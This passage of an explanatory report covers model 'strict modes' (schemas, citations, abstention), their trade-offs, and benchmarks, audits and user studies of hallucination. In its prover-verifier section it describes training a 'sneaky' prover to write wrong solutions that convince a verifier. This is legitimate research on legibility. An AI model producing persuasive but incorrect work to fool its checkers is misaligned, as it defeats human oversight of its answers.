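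According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), tolerating more invalid output brings no extra breadth for some collections. It is an open problem to determine when it does.

### What the theory means for a product

These theorems don't prove that every strict mode makes a model repetitive, because they assume a learner that sees only valid examples and is never told what is invalid. The learner also fails if it could produce even one invalid string, however unlikely. Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that a learner given labelled examples of invalid strings can achieve both goals for any countable list of candidates. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could serve the same purpose for real models.

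A strict mode often has a check that software can run on any output, which is better than having labelled examples. If the check is whether a reply fits a schema, the software can in principle allow every valid reply and keep their relative probabilities, as true conditioning does.

The theory matters more when nobody can compute the check, as with truth. A developer who trains a model only on true statements and wants it never to make a false one should expect it to leave out many true statements too. This hardly affects an employee who wants to know one notice period, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants twenty slogans, especially if the mode measures confidence by token probability, because a threshold would then remove the most unusual wordings first. An operator can test for this by making the same request twenty times with the mode on and twenty times with it off, then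 comparing the number of different acceptable replies.

### The cost of answers that are easy to check

An operator may want both a correct result and reasoning that a person can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that these goals can conflict. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

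The researchers then tried a different kind of training:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A large model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the cycle repeats.

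By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before it. But the method raised accuracy only half as much as rewarding correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the method and 80% for rewarding correctness alone.

Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax, though they warn that their experiment may overstate it. The same text had to serve as the model's working and as its explanation, and they suggested giving these jobs to separate models. Kim and Lee did so. One model, the solver, learned to get the right answer, and another, the translator, learned to rewrite the solution for a small verifier while keeping the answer. They tested this on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

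| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both, similar to Kirchner and colleagues' method | 22.3% |

The separate translator removed almost all of the accuracy loss, which is good evidence that a checkable format need not lower accuracy. The 22.3% figure may make the older method look worse than it is, because that model had no room to reason before writing its proof. The benefit to human readers is still unproven, because Kim and Lee observed only that the translations became shorter and more structured, and didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

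Like a citation added afterwards, a translated solution doesn't necessarily describe how the solver reached its answer. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a reader can check each step without knowing where it came from.

### Time and money

Some strict modes cost very little to run. Anthropic reports that turning on citations slightly increases input tokens, and it doesn't charge output tokens for the quoted text that its software copies in. Checks that run the model again cost more. The name-changing test needs four answers per question, and answering freely before reformatting roughly doubles the tokens used.

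The main drawback of a schema is that the first request to use it takes longer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that software must compile the grammar, which it then keeps until 24 hours after the last use. The system also adds format instructions to the prompt, and the customer pays for them.

Giving the model a way to abstain can make this problem worse. A field that accepts either a number or "null" has a union type. Anthropic allows at most 16 fields with such types across the strict schemas in a request, because they make compilation much slower. A payroll form with 20 fields, any of which might be missing from the contract, would exceed the limit if each could be "null". The developer could split the form into two requests, or use text fields that hold either the value or "not stated". Removing the "null" option instead would force the model to invent missing values.

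### When modes clash

Two checks together can reject more answers than either check alone. If 80% of a system's answers pass each check, between 60% and 80% pass both, depending on how much the failures overlap.

Some products don't allow certain strict features to be combined. Anthropic's system returns an error if a developer turns on citations and schema-enforced output in the same request, and AWS documents the same error for Anthropic's models on its platform. The citations feature inserts citation blocks between pieces of text, and a strict JSON schema leaves no place for them. A payroll team might reasonably want both a fixed form and a citation for every value, but it can't get them by using these two features together.

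Anthropic's workaround is to turn on citations and ask for one line per field, such as "notice_months: 3", which the developer's code then converts into structured data. With this method, nothing guarantees that the reply will follow the requested format. Asking for "only JSON" in the prompt doesn't cause an error, but the reply may contain few or no citations.

A developer could instead keep the schema and add a "clause" field that accepts only the numbers 1 to 22. The output would then have the right form and point to a real clause, and ordinary code could fetch that clause's text. This wouldn't ensure that the clause supports the value, but neither does Anthropic's citations feature. The two checks are therefore compatible in principle, but they conflict because of how Anthropic built the features.

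Safety refusals can also override a schema, so a program that reads a Claude model's output has to allow for replies that don't match the required form. A field for step-by-step reasoning is a sensible way to give a weaker model room to think, but it can trigger a refusal, and Anthropic advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead. The grammar that enforces the schema doesn't apply to the model's separate thinking, so the model can still reason freely before it fills in the form.

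### Does strictness always cost capability?

The claim is close to true for filters. Software that only withholds finished answers can't increase the number of correct ones. At best it removes only errors, and the filters described earlier all removed correct answers too. When errors are penalized, a filter can still improve the average score by withholding them.

Restrictions that act while the model writes can change its answer, sometimes for the better. Requiring exactly four letters made Llama 3 8B more accurate on the letters task, and a closed list of diseases helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose a diagnosis. In both cases, the restriction contained information about the correct answer.

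A restriction without such information is less useful and can make answers worse. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports that two models that answered tax questions directly scored far below four that reasoned first, and suggests that a format allowing only a single number may be part of the reason.

Information built into a restriction can also be wrong for a particular user. Suppose a payroll team knows its contracts set notice periods of one, three or six months, and limits the field to those numbers. The list would block the "12 months" error described earlier and should make the system more accurate for most employees. But the lead analyst's notice period depends on an undefined term, so the only correct answer is "unclear", which the list would exclude unless somebody had added it.

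## How strict modes are tested, in benchmarks, audits and user studies

A test of a strict mode needs cases that the allowed answers don't cover. For example, the payroll team would notice that its list lacks "unclear" only if it tried the form on somebody like the lead analyst. The test also needs to run the same model on the same questions with the mode on and off, because otherwise a low error rate could mean that the questions were easy.

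### The on-off comparison

The table below gives invented results for 100 questions about contracts, all of which can be answered from the documents. Each row groups answers given with strict mode off and shows what happened to them with it on.

| | On: correct | On: wrong | On: withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off: correct | 53 | 2 | 15 | 70 |
| Off: wrong | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 10 | 35 | 100 |

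The mode withheld 35 answers and cut mistakes from 30 to 10. Two right answers also became wrong, and two wrong ones became right. These changes cancel out in the totals. Software that only withholds finished answers can't cause them, so either the mode altered what the model wrote or the model's answers vary from run to run. A second run with the mode off would show how much they vary.

Whether the mode is worth having depends on the penalty L for each error:

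| Penalty (L) | Score with mode off | Score with mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 55 |
| 1 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | −20 | 25 |

The mode loses 15 correct answers and avoids 20 errors, so the two systems swap rank at L = 0.75. A vendor could make the mode look like a failure by reporting only accuracy, or like a clear success by reporting only errors.

In real results too, models with the same accuracy can have very different error rates. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about particular people and things, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time. But Llama was wrong 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer more often.

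The test also needs questions that the system should decline. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, counts correct, wrong and withheld answers to answerable questions, and wrong and withheld answers to unanswerable ones. A test without answerable questions is easy to beat. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions that a model should always decline, so a program that declined everything would score 100%. The paper also has a mixed set of 50 items, on which GPT-4o, when instructed to abstain, never answered without evidence but declined 10% of the answerable items.

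The unanswerable questions in a test should resemble those that users ask. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones, possibly because an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data. A test built from invented names could therefore make a strict mode look more cautious than it will be in use.

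### FACTS Grounding

The closest thing to a standard test of a sources-only mode comes from Google. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, collected 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to rely on that document. For example, one supplies a text on marijuana prosecutions and asks what one of the appeal courts concluded. Scoring takes three steps:

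1. Several language models act as judges and decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response.
2. The judges decide whether the response does what the user asked.
3. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks. The final score is an average across the judges.

The second step stops a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing. A model asked why revenue fell could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3", which is supported by the document but unhelpful. Disqualifying such replies lowered scores by 1 to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

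Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, replaced the judges and added three more tests, which cover questions answered from memory, with a search tool, and about images. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four. These were some of the results in December 2025:

| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search | Images | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
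| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 50.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro led overall because it scored higher on memory and search, but it scored lower on grounding than the model it replaced. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that ranked eighth overall, matched it on grounding, though Flash was also one of the two judges, which may have helped. The relevant score for choosing a model for a sources-only mode is grounding (the first column), not the overall score. In March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search with 85.6% and on memory with 78.9%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

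FACTS Grounding doesn't test whether a model abstains when the answer is missing, because the supplied document can answer every request. This is a large gap in a test of strict modes, since sources-only modes fail most often when the answer is missing. The prompts also leave out calculations and questions that need expertise. Every prompt includes the instruction to use the document, so the scores can't be used to measure that instruction's effect.

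### SimpleQA Verified and its F1 score

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, includes 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates and questions whose sources disagreed, corrected some answers, and kept 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. Models answer them from what they learned in training.

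The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, this simplifies to

F1 = 2C / (N + A)

F1 gives some credit for abstaining, but not much. Suppose the model considers one more answer, which has probability p of being right. Giving it adds p to C on average and 1 to A, so F1 rises whenever

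p > F1 / 2

A model with an F1 of 0.72 raises its score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 36%, and a model with an F1 of 0.24 does so whenever its chance is above 12%. In terms of the reject rule, F1 sets a penalty below 1 for every model, and the penalty is smallest for the weakest models, which have the most to gain from declining. In the invented example, F1 falls from 0.70 to 0.67 when the strict mode is turned on.

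Penalizing wrong answers would reverse the ranking of two models on the memory test in FACTS. Cheng and colleagues report an F1 of 32.8 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 24.2 for GPT-5 mini. Claude got 30.5% of the questions right and about 55% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and about 16% wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5 mini would score about 0 and Claude about −25.

Google's models have improved quickly on SimpleQA Verified, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025). Later scores depend on who ran the test. The research institute Epoch AI reports simple accuracy instead of F1, according to its page *SimpleQA Verified*. In August 2026, it added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess.

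Epoch made this change because models differed so much in how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The new instruction cut the average rate from 15% to under 1%. The test is now a better measure of what a model knows, but it can't be used to judge whether a model declines the right questions. Epoch has retired the earlier scores, although comparing them with the new ones would have shown how many questions each model had declined but could answer correctly.

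SimpleQA has also become too easy for models that can search. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with web search got 95.1% of the original questions right, and about 3% of the answer key is wrong.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test that penalises errors directly. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The main score is

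index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

This is the reject rule with L = 1. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + withheld)

It measures how often the model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, which isn't the same as selective risk. Here is how the measures in this section treat the invented example:

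| Measure | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| F1 | 70% | 67% |
| Omniscience index | 40 | 45 |
| Selective risk | 30% | 15% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 22% |

A system that answers every question and gets only one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, so a customer who reads the rate as the chance that an answer is wrong will be badly misled.

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8, and a program that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36 with a score of 0. In October 2026, the company behind the test, Artificial Analysis (2026), removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and corrected faulty ones. These changes lowered scores by two points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 then led with 48. The current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an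 accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, compared with the top index of 4.8 about a year earlier.

Those two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong. On the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. Its high index comes mainly from knowing a lot. About 13% of its clear-cut answers are wrong. With the payroll team's penalty of 9, it would score about −29 on these questions, so refusing everything would still be better.

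Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is too small to know many of the expert facts in this test, so it presumably declines most of the questions. A vendor can truthfully advertise a very low hallucination rate for a model that rarely answers, so customers should also ask for its accuracy.

The test uses one prompt and one penalty, so it doesn't show whether a model would become more careful if the user asked for 90% certainty. Open rubrics, which put the penalty in the prompt, test that. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the questions' wording may favour models from the same family as GPT-5, which generated and revised them.

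### When the grader is a model

All these benchmarks use a language model to mark the answers. For FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues compared three possible judges with human labels. With each judge's best prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved 56% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and GPT-4o 32%. On average, the models also rated their own responses 3.23% higher than those of other models, which is why the benchmark uses several judges.

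The newer judges still make many errors. The rates that Cheng and colleagues published imply these counts for a test set of 320 responses:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses approved | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

Gemini's judgments matched the human raters' 76% of the time, and GPT-5's matched 72% of the time. A judge that approved everything would have matched them 79% of the time, because most of the responses were grounded. An agreement rate is therefore of little use without the rates at which the judge approves ungrounded responses and rejects grounded ones.

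Such errors squeeze the scores together. Let g be the true share of grounded responses, a the share of grounded responses that the judge approves, and b the share of ungrounded responses that it approves. The measured score is

m = a × g + b × (1 − g)

Averaged over the two judges, a is 0.78 and b is 0.42. The formula then gives a score of 78% to a model whose responses are all grounded, 71% to one with 80% grounded, and 42% to one with none. A true gap of 20 points between the first two would appear as a gap of 7, and GPT-5.2's 76% could be close to the highest possible score. This is only a rough guide, because the judges' error rates vary with the model being scored. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29%, below the formula's minimum of 42%, although disqualified responses could explain part of the difference.

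An operator can use the same formula in reverse. After marking a few hundred responses by hand to estimate a and b, the operator calculates

g = (m − b) / (a − b)

With GPT-5's rates (a = 0.73, b = 0.32), a measured score of 65% would mean about 80% of the responses were grounded. But if the strict mode changes the style of the answers, the judge's error rates may change too, so the hand-marked sample should include responses from both runs.

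Abstentions cause a separate problem, because a grader has to recognise them. Haas and colleagues had a model grade the same replies ten times and looked at the replies whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in a department. The answer key gives seven, but the reply was that the series never states the number and that it must have been a long time. That reply could be graded as a wrong answer or as an abstention. Strict modes produce many replies like this, so the count of withheld answers can depend heavily on the grader's instructions.

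### Conversations with web search on and off

The main experiment by Fan and colleagues is a good example of an on-off comparison, although it switches web search on and off, not a strict mode. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user and generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a judge that could open web pages and PDFs checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. The table gives the share of claims that failed or, for programming, the share of whole responses that failed.

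| | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Search on | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate but left it at 30%, the lowest of any configuration. But with search on, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude did slightly worse on programming, which an overall average would not have shown.

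Search was much better at preventing invented references than unsupported claims. With search on, GPT-5.2's rate of bad references on research papers fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the sources still didn't support 51.6% of its claims. The models could find papers but often couldn't open the PDFs. In the three fields that required citations, failures also became more common as conversations went on, partly because models repeated their own bad references. Between 3 and 20% of the bad references in the first reply reappeared later. Most benchmarks use one question at a time, so they would miss this.

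These percentages count claims without adequate support, many of which may be true. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about support, but this check covered claims from only ten responses. Both models are about a year old, so current systems may do considerably better.

### The legal research audit

Unlike a benchmark, which tests a model, an audit tests the product that customers buy. Lawyers have good reason to want audits, because several have filed documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. Vendors have offered research tools as the solution, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations".

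Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three fetch legal documents and write an answer with citations. The researchers registered their design in advance and included questions with false premises, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage (she was in the majority). They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

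Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60% of the questions, so nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinations. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval evidently reduced hallucinations, but none of the products came close to eliminating them.

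LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations, not the accuracy of the whole answer. It guaranteed that answers could be traced to a source, but many customers will have understood that the source supported the answer. Thomson Reuters objected that an early version of the study had used Ask Practical Law AI for questions it wasn't built for, and then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool. It also reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which were based on how customers use the product. That figure and the audit's can both be right, because the researchers chose many of their questions to be difficult. A lawyer with an ordinary question should expect fewer errors than the audit found, but can't tell how many fewer from a figure the vendor measured itself.

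In 2026, Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from this audit but put them to general-purpose models, so their results don't show whether the legal products have improved. Artificial Analysis now tests AI agents on 120 private legal tasks, using a benchmark built with the legal AI company Harvey. An agent gets no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. This scoring is sensible for work that a court will read, but it gives no credit for stopping to say that the sources are insufficient.

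Auditors can also penalize errors without the vendor's cooperation. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test of retrieval products that deducts 4 points for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The products receive plain questions without the scoring rule, so the test measures how cautious they are by default, as customers would use them. Stating the penalty in the prompt would instead measure how well they follow instructions.

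### What people do with citations and doubt

Suppose a strict mode works as intended. It helps only if people use its answers sensibly, and two experiments bear on this.

Yifan Ding, Matthew Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations reported less trust. Because the researchers controlled which citations people saw, the study is good evidence that the mere presence of citations raises trust. The evidence that checking lowers trust is weaker, because people chose whether to check, and those who did may already have been suspicious.

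A mode that requires citations but doesn't check them could therefore make users more confident in unsupported answers.

Expressions of doubt have the opposite effect. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

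Kim, Liao and colleagues measured whether people reached the right answer, which is more informative than asking how much they trust a system. Their result also suggests that a strict mode could give some doubtful answers with a first-person warning instead of withholding them all. This would only work where a person reads the warning, not where the answer goes straight into a payroll program.

There is little direct evidence on whether people choose a strict mode. The best available is the estimate that most use of Bing Chat was in the default style. Neither of the two experiments above let people pick a mode. A useful experiment would make strict mode the default for a random group of users, record who switches it off, and check users' final decisions against the right answers.

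Those final decisions matter because users still need an answer when the strict mode withholds one. In the invented example, the mode cut wrong answers from 30 to 10 and withheld 35 answers. If users accept every answer they get, guess when they get none, and guess wrong 40% of the time, they make another 14 mistakes. The total is then 24, against 30 with the mode off, so most of the benefit is lost. If they read the contract instead of guessing, they might make hardly any further mistakes.

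### What each kind of test can show

| | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether a setting changes a model's answers to identical questions | Whether a finished product, with its own search and prompts, behaves the same way |
| Audit | How often a product on sale fails on chosen questions | Which part of the product failed, or how it performs after an update |
| User study | Whether people notice errors, check sources and make better decisions | How often the system is wrong in ordinary use |

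Comparing results with a strict mode on and off is easiest in a benchmark, because the researcher can hold everything except the setting constant. Auditors can make this comparison only if the product has a switch. Liu and colleagues asked Bing's three styles the same supplement questions, but the legal products that Magesh and colleagues tested had no looser mode. Magesh and colleagues could use GPT-4 as a reference point, but it differed from those products in much more than its access to documents.

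An operator is better placed to test a strict mode than any of these researchers, because it has access to the real product and its users and can turn the mode on and off. A few hundred past questions with hand-checked answers are enough for a first comparison. The operator should keep these questions private and rerun them after every update, since a vendor can change the model or the search without renaming the setting.
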